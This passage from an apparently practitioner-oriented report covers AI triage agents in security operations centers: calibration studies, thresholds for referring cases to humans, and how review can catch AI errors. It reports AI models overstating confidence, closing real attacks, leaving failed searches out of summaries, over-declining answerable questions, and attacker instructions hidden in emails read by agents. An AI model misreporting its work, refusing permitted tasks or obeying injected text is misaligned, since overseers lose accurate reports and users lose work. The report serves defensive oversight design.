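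Zeltser's test has another weakness when the AI closes an alert or a reported email. The test classes this as a write because the AI can reopen the case, but nobody will ask it to do so unless they discover the mistake. Zeltser's row for reports from outside security researchers handles this better. The AI may close exact duplicates, a person checks a sample every week, and the AI can lose its autonomy if it wrongly closes even one report.

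Attackers also write many of the emails that a phishing agent reads, and can hide instructions in them. When an AI reads untrusted material, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for any action where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, or else tighter limits on the action. Microsoft's practice of closing "benign" emails without human review meets this recommendation only if the organization restricts which emails the agent may close.

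If analysts approve every isolation within seconds, a workflow recorded as L2 operates like L4, but without the later review. The organization should therefore record the override rate and the results of any seeded cases alongside the level. If these show that approval catches few errors, the organization should either improve the review, or record that the AI decides and add suitable limits. A limit enforced by software, such as a cap of five workstations, still works when nobody is paying attention.

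Some products can't require approval for one type of action while allowing another. In that case, Zeltser advises relying on a manual check or lowering the AI's level to one the organization can enforce. An agent that works in several workflows should have a separate identity in each. Otherwise, permission to delete records in one workflow could let it delete them in another.

Every row has an expiry date, and a significant change to the AI model also reopens the decision. If the accountable person doesn't renew an expired row, any action above L2 drops to L2, and the AI needs approval again. The organization needs enough staff to handle those approvals. A SOC that has let its AI isolate machines without approval for a year may have no analyst available at three in the morning to approve an isolation.

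## Making the AI say when it does not know

An AI that is allowed to close cases on its own should still refer some of them to a person without giving a verdict. A sound verdict requires four things that an AI can lack, and what the AI should do depends on which one is missing.

| What the AI lacks | Example | Response | How to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The evidence about a sign-in points both ways | An analyst weighs the evidence | Compare the AI's stated confidence with its past results |
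| Data | A mail server's log is unavailable | Someone restores access and the AI tries again | Software records failed and empty searches |
| A track record | The alert comes from a newly bought product | A person decides until test results exist | Software compares the alert with a list of tested types |
| The right to decide | Stopping an attack means shutting down a hospital's booking system | The hospital's managers decide | A written rule lists the actions that need an owner's approval |

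A single percentage hides these differences. "70% benign" could reflect conflicting evidence or a missing log, and an AI can report 99% confidence on a type of alert that nobody has tested it on. Only low confidence depends on the AI's assessment of itself. Ordinary software can detect much of the rest, for example by listing the records that each type of alert requires and flagging any that the AI didn't retrieve.

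### A triage note that shows its gaps

Suppose an alert reports that a payroll employee signed in from Lisbon at 2:14 a.m. An AI might write this (invented) note:

> The employee signed in from Lisbon with a familiar browser and passed two-factor authentication. The investigation found no malicious activity after the sign-in. The pattern is consistent with business travel. Verdict: benign (99% confidence). No action required.

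Each sentence about the evidence could be true and still mislead. In this example, the investigation found no malicious activity because the mailbox log didn't load. The AI also has no access to travel records, so the business trip is a guess. A more useful note on the same alert would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign, provisional until someone checks the mailbox log |
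| Evidence | Correct password and second factor at 2:14 a.m.; same browser as last week (links to both records) |
| Not checked | Mailbox log (server error); travel records (no access) |
| What would change the verdict | A new mail-forwarding rule after 2:14 a.m., or word from the employee that she isn't in Lisbon |
| Track record | 12 past alerts of this type with known answers, too few for an error rate |
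| Decision for someone else | Whether to lock the account on payday (payroll manager) |

An analyst who reads this knows to open the mailbox log first. Software should fill in the "Not checked" field from its record of the searches, because a model can leave a failed search out of its summary. If the organization requires the mailbox log for this type of alert, the software should refer the case and withhold the provisional verdict.

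The fields should also stay with the ticket after an analyst edits the text, because analysts sometimes delete an AI's statements of uncertainty, as analysts at the university SOC did.

### What stated confidence is worth

An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence at each level matches how often it is right at that level. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 cases as 99% likely to be benign. If it is well calibrated, about 10 of them are attacks. If 30 are attacks, only 97% of the cases are benign, and an organization that trusted the AI and closed them all has dismissed three times as many attacks as it expected.

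Calibration alone isn't enough. In a security operations center where one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an AI could give every alert a 99.99% chance of being benign and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help distinguish the attack from the other alerts.

Language models usually overstate their confidence, especially on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks ranging from science trivia to law-school logic problems. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy tasks. On one of the hardest tasks, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, they reported a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was under 10%. If triage follows this pattern, an AI's stated confidence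 will be least reliable on difficult alerts, where analysts need it most.

Models trained to reason step by step did better on the age predictions. Their confidence differed from the true chance by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 mostly newer models. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for best at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence.

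The Brier score penalizes uncertainty as well as poor calibration, so that result doesn't prove all five were badly calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Still, larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, which is a concern for SOCs that use small, cheap models to handle large volumes of alerts.

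Stated confidence was also a weak safeguard in a triage test. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company under 26 types of attack and let two Google models close any alert they called benign with at least 70% confidence. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed 31 to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 31 alerts that showed an attack. When Canale required 90% confidence and a risk score below a fixed limit, 17 of those 31 were still closed.

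Canale also trained a small model for triage. It gave 90% confidence with every answer because every training example contained that number, so a 90% threshold didn't stop any of its answers. Small models can do much the same without such training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with three to nine billion parameters output near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

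### When to refer a case

How sure an AI must be to close a case depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a case is an attack, L the loss if everyone misses it, r the share of such attacks that a reviewer catches, and C the cost of a review. If the AI would otherwise close the case, a review prevents an average loss of p × r × L. The AI should refer the case when this exceeds the cost of the review:

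p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

If a review costs $40, a missed threat costs $50,000 and the reviewer catches every threat, the threshold is 40 / 50,000, or 0.08%. If the reviewer catches only 54%, as analysts did when shown false "benign" verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial, the threshold rises to about 0.15%.

| Chance of an attack | Average loss that a $40 review prevents (54% catch rate) | Better choice |
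|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2.70 | Close |
| 0.15% | About $40 | Either |
| 1% (a correct "99% benign") | $270 | Refer |
| 3% (a "99% benign" that is really 97%) | $810 | Refer |

Even a perfectly calibrated AI would therefore have to be about 99.85% sure to close this case, so 99% is not enough. 99% sounds reassuring only because people forget how rare attacks are. In the SOC with one attack per 10,000 alerts, an AI that rates an alert "99% benign" is judging it 100 times as likely to be an attack as the average alert.

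The threshold changes with the case. If the worst likely loss is $2,000, as it might be for an isolated test machine, the threshold is 3.7% and a well-calibrated 99% confidence is enough. The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer sees. Analysts in the trial who saw no AI verdict had a catch rate of 83%, which would put the threshold at about 0.10%. This is one reason to leave out the AI's verdict when referring a case. The cost of a review should include the false alarms that reviewers raise as well as their reading time.

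An organization can't get the required precision by asking a model for a percentage. In the age-prediction test, the models that weren't trained to reason gave rounded numbers 91% of the time, and a model that only answers 95% or 99% can't express 99.85%. It is more practical to sort cases into groups, such as one type of alert on one type of machine, and use each group's measured attack rate as p. Even a recheck that finds no attacks has to cover about 2,000 closed cases before the organization can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.15%.

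If the rule refers more cases than the staff can handle, the organization can rank them by p × r × L and review as many as time allows, starting from the top. It should record the rest as an accepted risk, with an owner and an expiry date, because the AI wasn't certain enough to justify closing them.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An organization could write the threshold into the AI's instructions, but the evidence that the model would follow it is poor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests encourage models to guess. Most popular benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers choose and tune models partly by these scores.

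Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 over 4,000 factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for declining. The models declined more often when the credit was higher. But when declining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

Smaller models responded even less to the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. They declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the required certainty from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

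A model can also decline too readily. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to answer four-option questions only if their confidence was above a set threshold. According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably make models decline to answer when they should. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that, in results from a benchmark called AbstentionBench, training models to reason sometimes made them worse at declining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) similarly found that models in the GPT-5.4 family declined instructions for robots less often at higher reasoning effort. A model may therefore report well-calibrated confidence and still answer when it should decline.

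The latest models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of saying they don't know. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, at 79%, but it appears to have answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. The 12% is inferred from its net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. None of the questions were security alerts, so a buyer still has to test a model on the organization's own cases.

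In a safer design, the model supplies evidence and a score, and separate software applies the threshold. Canale recommends calculating confidence from the probability that the model internally assigns to its verdict, then adjusting it using past alerts with known answers. Canale did not test this method. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a similar layer for network alerts. The layer works with any underlying model and passes alerts to an analyst when the system abstains.

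The adjustment has to be based on cases similar to the ones the AI will handle. When Moon calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at the 75% level than offering the models the option to abstain. A threshold set on last year's phishing reports may likewise be wrong for cloud alerts.

Software can also run an investigation twice and refer the case if the verdicts differ. Kalai and colleagues tried this with factual questions. Their published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the questions, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and there were many of these in the earlier triage tests.

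### How people respond to stated uncertainty

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a study from January 2026, reports that a badly designed confidence display sharply increases missed attacks and a better one nearly eliminates them. However, the study simulated the analysts by applying a fixed rule for each display to the output of two conventional detection models.

| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Missed attacks (model 1 / model 2) | False alarms (model 1 / model 2) |
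|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% chance of attack | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence and a recommendation | 9.1% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

The study assumed that analysts who see raw confidence escalate only at 70% or higher, and that analysts who see a recommendation always follow it. The results therefore show mainly that a lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. Even under those assumptions, showing raw confidence barely increased missed attacks for the second model. An extra rule to escalate uncertain alerts had no effect, because it covered alerts with a 45 to 55% chance of attack, which the 9.1% threshold already escalated. The study describes a planned experiment with 40 real participants but reports no results from it.

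The 9.1% threshold comes from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, since 1 / (1 + 10) is about 9.1%. The referral rule with a perfect reviewer uses almost the same calculation. With a $50,000 loss and a $40 review, the ratio is 1,250 to one, so the threshold drops to about 0.08%.

Experiments suggest that the wording and length of an explanation both affect how people judge an AI's answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right, based on its explanations. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the extra text didn't make the answer more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better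 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were older and most participants weren't experts, but the result is a reason to keep triage notes short.

More detail about uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

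- Red shading on uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often.
- A score for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, and less confident in their own answers.
- One score for the whole answer also lowered their confidence in their own answers, without making them agree more.

None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores for each step may have made people think someone had already checked the answer. An organization should therefore measure whether a display leads reviewers to check more. The three displays also used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in their results.

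Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...". None of these studies tested a note that names a missing record, but such a note at least gives the reader something specific to check, which a percentage doesn't.

### Too much hedging and too many referrals

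A warning on every answer carries no information, and people learn to ignore it. For instance, an employee acted on the Meta agent's post despite its footer disclaimer. An organization can test whether an AI's hedges are informative by comparing the AI's error rates on cases with and without them. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 400 of the cases "uncertain". If 20 of the errors are among those 400, the error rate is 5% in both groups and the label is useless. If 45 are, the error rate in the other 600 cases is below 1%, and reviewers can focus on the marked ones.

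An AI that makes too many referrals puts work back in the queue it was supposed to shorten. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models whose developers had trained them to decline when they lacked support for an answer. This training made one small model much less useful. Its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, largely because it declined questions that other models answered correctly. It was hardly more reliable on the questions it did attempt, getting 52.2% right, compared with 50.3% for the model without this training. The test was somewhat unfair to this model, because it was trained to rely only on the documents supplied, while the test also accepted answers from general knowledge.

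A high referral rate isn't always a fault. AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, referred more alerts than its rivals, but nearly all the alerts it referred were real attacks. The published figures imply that it referred only about 1% of harmless alerts. If that held in a security operations center with 10,000 alerts a day, including one attack, analysts would get roughly 110 referrals. Reviewing them at $40 each would cost $4,400 a day, compared with $400,000 for reviewing every alert.

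Referrals also become less useful as their number grows, because reviewers who handle many cases in a row miss more. At the 5% catch rate that people reached late in Anthropic's study of command approvals, the referral threshold in the $50,000 example would rise to 1.6%. An AI that was 99% sure could then close a case without referring it, but only because reviewers would catch so little.

A test for both failures has to include cases the AI should decide and cases it should refer. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), AbstentionBench does this by pairing unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so that a model can't score well by declining everything. A SOC can build a similar set from its own closed cases.

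| Test case | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A solved case with complete records | Give the right verdict |
| The same case without one essential log | Name the missing log and refer the case |
| An alert from an invented security product | Refer the case as an untested type |
| A request to disable "J. Smith" when two employees have that name | Ask which one |
| An access request that cites an approval nobody gave | Report that no record of the approval exists |
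| A proposal to leave a payment system unrepaired for a month | Refer the decision to the system's owner |

The invented product is a useful stand-in for rare real products, because *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behavior on nonexistent concepts reliably predicts their behavior on rare ones. The request about J. Smith tests a particularly common weakness. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, six models declined 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of instructions that could refer to more than one object.

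The organization should also run the same cases with different stakes, such as a possible loss of $500 and then $500,000. The AI should refer more cases when the possible loss is larger, and it should never refer a case at $500 but close it at $500,000. Moon ran a similar consistency check on the small models by varying the required certainty, and one of them made contradictory decisions on 40% of the questions.

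## Setting up human review that can catch errors

A person who reviews a verdict or a referred case must be able to reach a different conclusion from the AI's. The reviewer needs time, evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and the skill to interpret it, and must not be penalized for a reasonable override. Suppose the payroll employee's sign-in from Lisbon really was an attack, and the intruder set up a rule that forwards her mail. The AI classified the alert as benign without data from the mailbox log.

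- A reviewer with no time approves the verdict without opening the log.
- A reviewer with no independent evidence can't open the log and rereads the AI's note instead.
- A reviewer with too little skill sees the forwarding rule but doesn't know that it often means a stolen account.
- A reviewer who fears a penalty recognizes the danger, remembers the colleague who got into trouble for locking an account on payday, and approves anyway.

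All four tickets show that a human approved a "benign" verdict. Fixing one problem may achieve nothing while another remains. For example, more time doesn't help a reviewer who can't open the log.

### Careful review takes almost as long as the work

A reviewer who relies on an AI-written summary may never see the fact that would change the decision. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Google analysts compared summaries of 50 closed incidents by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, with those colleagues had written at the time. The 18 analysts had most of what a reviewer needs, and 12 of them had more than ten years' experience. They preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons, and found that the AI had left out important details in 35% of cases and made factual errors in 42%.

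In the next part, analysts read the full incident record and then corrected an AI draft. They reported fixing factual errors in 59% of 75 drafts. The task took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the time probably went into learning about the incident, which someone reviewing an AI's investigation would also have to do, unlike an analyst who had handled the case.

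Two other analysts then compared the corrected drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the corrected drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%. The comparison probably favors the drafts, because the people who wrote the originals were busy with real incidents. It also measured preference, not how many errors the editors had missed.

Practitioners' accounts of checking a model's work vary widely. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang et al., Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, 2026) analyzed 892 posts about language models from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. One analyst wrote that a model had cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two, with a person still reviewing the result. Another wrote that the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Only ten posts complained about this extra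 work, but 55 of the 58 that discussed reliability were negative. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's job, and Reddit users may be unusually interested in new technology, so these counts don't show how common each experience is.

An organization can estimate how much time careful review would take. If an AI gives 400 verdicts a day and each takes five minutes to check, the team needs about 33 hours of review a day, or six people who can each review for six hours. A team with only ten hours a day can check 120 verdicts properly or spend 90 seconds on each of the 400.

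Suppose all 400 verdicts are "benign" and ten are wrong. The table uses catch rates from earlier studies to show what the team might find.

| How the team spends ten hours | Wrong verdicts it looks at | Assumed catch rate | Wrong verdicts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 chosen at random, five minutes each | 3 | 83% (phishing analysts without AI) | 2.5 |
| The 120 riskiest, five minutes each | 6 (assumed) | 83% | 5.0 |
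| All 400, 90 seconds each | 10 | 14% (Anthropic's testers) | 1.4 |
| All 400, 90 seconds each | 10 | 54% (phishing analysts shown a wrong "benign" verdict) | 5.4 |

A quick look at all 400 verdicts is better than examining a random 120 if it catches more than 25% of the errors, and better than examining the riskiest 120 if it catches more than 50%. Whether a quick look can catch that many depends on the task. The phishing analysts needed only about two minutes per email because each email came with a folder of evidence. If a proper check means searching several logs, a reviewer can't do it in 90 seconds, and the 14% figure is more realistic. At the phishing trial's rates, the team would also raise about 55 false alarms if it looked at all 400 verdicts, compared with about 40 if it examined 120 cases without seeing the AI's verdict.

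The choice also affects the record. If the team examines 120 verdicts, it can record that the AI decided the other 280, whereas glancing at all 400 leaves 400 human approvals, most of which may mean very little. Better software could remove the need to choose. If it gathered the relevant records so that a proper check took 90 seconds, the team could check every case in ten hours.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on approvals per shift. A reviewer with five hours can check 60 cases at five minutes each, so one who approves 150 has hurried. Some evidence suggests that long runs of approvals are harmful. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, and *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes people in a simulated SOC who checked less as the alerts went on. But neither study tested a limit. An organization that sets one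 also has to decide what happens to the remaining cases, or reviewers will face a larger backlog the next day.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The best-known experiment on deciding first is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which predates today's language models. In it, 199 people looked at photos of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the photos. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

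| | Right ingredient, all photos | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, a fairly small effect (0.36 standard deviations). When the suggestions were wrong, people still did much worse than those working without AI. Their accuracy across all photos hardly changed, which implies that they also rejected some correct suggestions. That can still be worthwhile for a SOC, where a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm.

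The figures combine all three forms of forcing, which didn't differ significantly, so they don't isolate the effect of deciding first. Participants also found the forcing designs more complicated, and those who more strongly liked and trusted a design tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a SOC shouldn't judge such a safeguard by whether analysts enjoy using it.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The three kinds of forcing it tested failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

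The phishing trial's catch rates allow a rough estimate of how much deciding first would help in security. Suppose analysts decide first and catch 83% of the attacks, then see the AI's wrong verdict and give up a correct answer 20% of the time, as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets. They would still catch about 66%, compared with 54% if they saw the verdict from the start. But they would have to investigate every case themselves, which would use up most of the time the AI saves. Deciding first therefore suits referred cases and high-risk decisions better than the whole queue.

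A simpler option is to show reviewers the evidence before the verdict, without asking for a written judgment in between. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested a similar change in order with 312 people, who estimated a quantity and saw a number that could pull their estimates toward it. Their estimates moved 51% of the way from that number to the truth when they saw the number before the relevant information, and 68% when they saw it afterward. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper reports 0.52 standard deviations while its averages imply nearly 0.8. The experiment also didn't involve AI verdicts, but a SOC can try the change with very little effort.

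### When explanations help

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or persuade the reviewer that there isn't one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) investigated when each happens. Participants tried to find the exit from a maze with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

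The drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong advice on small and medium mazes, but it made them accept wrong advice less often on the largest ones, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

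Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Every wrong answer in their mazes also came with a visible mistake. Security work often lacks that advantage, and a language model can justify a wrong verdict without making a visible mistake.

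An AI's explanations can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Explanations made them agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources and visible contradictions made them agree less with wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong.

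The form of the explanation matters too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions on questions about tutoring and found that written reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

Asking the AI more questions is a weak substitute for checking its evidence. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people first answered questions with ChatGPT's help and then could challenge it. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Most who avoided ChatGPT's mistakes had checked a source.

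For the Lisbon alert, a useful explanation would be that the mailbox log shows no new forwarding rule after 2:14 a.m., with a link to the exact entries. A reviewer can check that in seconds, and a missing log would be obvious. Three paragraphs on why the sign-in resembles business travel would take longer to read and give the reviewer nothing to check. Confident wording makes the problem worse, since participants in Malamas and Koutras's simulation accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones. However, the paper doesn't report the number of participants or an effect size, and some participants were not security analysts.

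An AI can also argue against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with science and mathematics problems that participants couldn't easily solve themselves. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The rates at which people accepted wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
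|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but those who saw the full reasoning made the same share of correct judgments. Palod and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the two-sided format the only one that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, a gain from 54% to 60% could easily be chance. Still, a SOC where missed attacks are the main worry has some reason to try showing both sides, for example by requiring every "benign" verdict to include the best case that the alert is an attack.

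### Reasons and second reviewers

Microsoft's triage agent prompts analysts for a reason only when they override its verdict, which makes agreeing easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that such incentives affect how people use AI advice. People solving mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents. An organization can remove the imbalance by requiring a reason for both choices.

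*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting among the methods researchers have used to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. The argument for requiring a reason to accept rests mainly on this general research and on the incentive. The effect of this requirement alone on security reviewers is unknown.

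Having the reviewer select the record that rules out an attack is better than providing a free-text box, which reviewers would probably fill with "looks fine" or with sentences the AI wrote. If no such record exists, the case stays open. AIDA's rule for closing alerts was similar.

The form won't help if managers punish overrides that turn out to be wrong. They should judge an override by the evidence the reviewer had at the time. An analyst who locks an account because of an unexplained forwarding rule has made a reasonable decision, even if the employee later says she created the rule herself.

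The organization can require a second reviewer for irreversible actions, such as wiping a server. How much this helps depends on whether the two people judge separately. If each independently catches 54% of wrong verdicts, together they catch 79% (1 − 0.46²). If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only 10% of what the first missed, together they catch 59%. Anthropic's testers added even less to the automated check.

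The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence without the AI's verdict or the colleague's decision, and the software should hold the action until both reviewers have answered. The extra time is modest if such actions are rare. In the staffing example, ten such actions a day would take 50 minutes of the team's ten hours.

### Skill and untested advice

Skill reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI Knows Best?*, experienced tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 76% for other participants. When the AI added written reasoning, the figures were 75% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that even highly trained pilots are subject to automation bias and that cockpit design contributes to it. CSET recommends qualification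 standards for people who use AI systems, but qualified users still need an interface that shows them the evidence.

*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) proposes four "critical success factors" for these centers: task-based automation, process-based automation, appraisal of the automation's performance, and analyst training on automated systems. The abstract states that applying them achieves a beneficial balance between analysts and automation, but it reports no test of this. The trial of physicians trained in AI also gives reason to doubt that training alone would be enough.

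Much of the advice from the research on security teams is likewise opinion, even when it appears beside experimental results.

| Recommendation | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let analysts correct AI drafts of incident summaries | Kramer and colleagues | Tested: two analysts preferred the result in 77% of comparisons |
| Have other analysts recheck a sample of summaries | Kramer and colleagues | Proposed, not tested |
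| Show analysts how reliable the AI is on the task at hand | Nath and colleagues | Proposed as a research topic |
| Develop training in which analysts and AI learn from each other | Nath and colleagues | Proposed as a research topic |
| Apply the four success factors | Tilbury and Flowerday | Proposed, with no test reported in the abstract |

Nath and colleagues also identify a problem that better screens can't solve. Practitioners expect AI to take over entry-level work, but analysts need that work to develop the judgment to review an AI. Experienced analysts may also lose skill. A SOC can address part of this with the cases its analysts already review without seeing the AI's verdict. If junior analysts investigate some of these cases first and a senior colleague goes over the results, the SOC can check the AI and give its future reviewers practice in the same hours.

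## Assigning responsibility for decisions the AI shaped

Even a careful review process lets some errors through, and somebody then has to answer for them. For example, an employee moves from payroll to marketing but still signs in to the payroll system occasionally, so the AI recommends approving their access. The reviewer, who has an hour to check 200 names, accepts the recommendation. Two months later, an attacker steals the employee's password and downloads the bank details of 3,000 colleagues.

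At least four parties contributed to the wrong approval, and each can point to another.

| Who | What they did | Whom they can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Approved the access after about 18 seconds | The manager, who allowed one hour for 200 names |
| Manager | Set the workload | The security chief, who promised that the AI would make reviews faster |
| Security chief | Chose the tool | The vendor, whose product ignored job changes |
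| Vendor | Sold a tool that judges need by sign-ins | The reviewer, who had the final decision |

Each of these excuses has some merit, although the access log shows only the reviewer's name. A proper check would have taken about 17 hours at five minutes a name, so the manager had all but ensured that most names would go unchecked. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes how scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance.

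### Gaps, crumple zones and many hands

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a term Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980 for decisions in government. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, there may be no one who did enough to deserve all the blame. The problem is older than AI and would arise here even if the recommendation had come from a spreadsheet.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for the actions of machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does, but nobody can fully predict a machine that changes its behavior through learning. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. The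 gap grows as people lose direct control, according to the summary of his view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

The payroll error doesn't fit this account well. A rule that treats a recent sign-in as proof of need is simple, and the security chief could have found its weakness by reading the manual. A language model is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because nobody can predict which requests it will misjudge. An organization can still measure how often it misjudges requests and decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

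Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries instead that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

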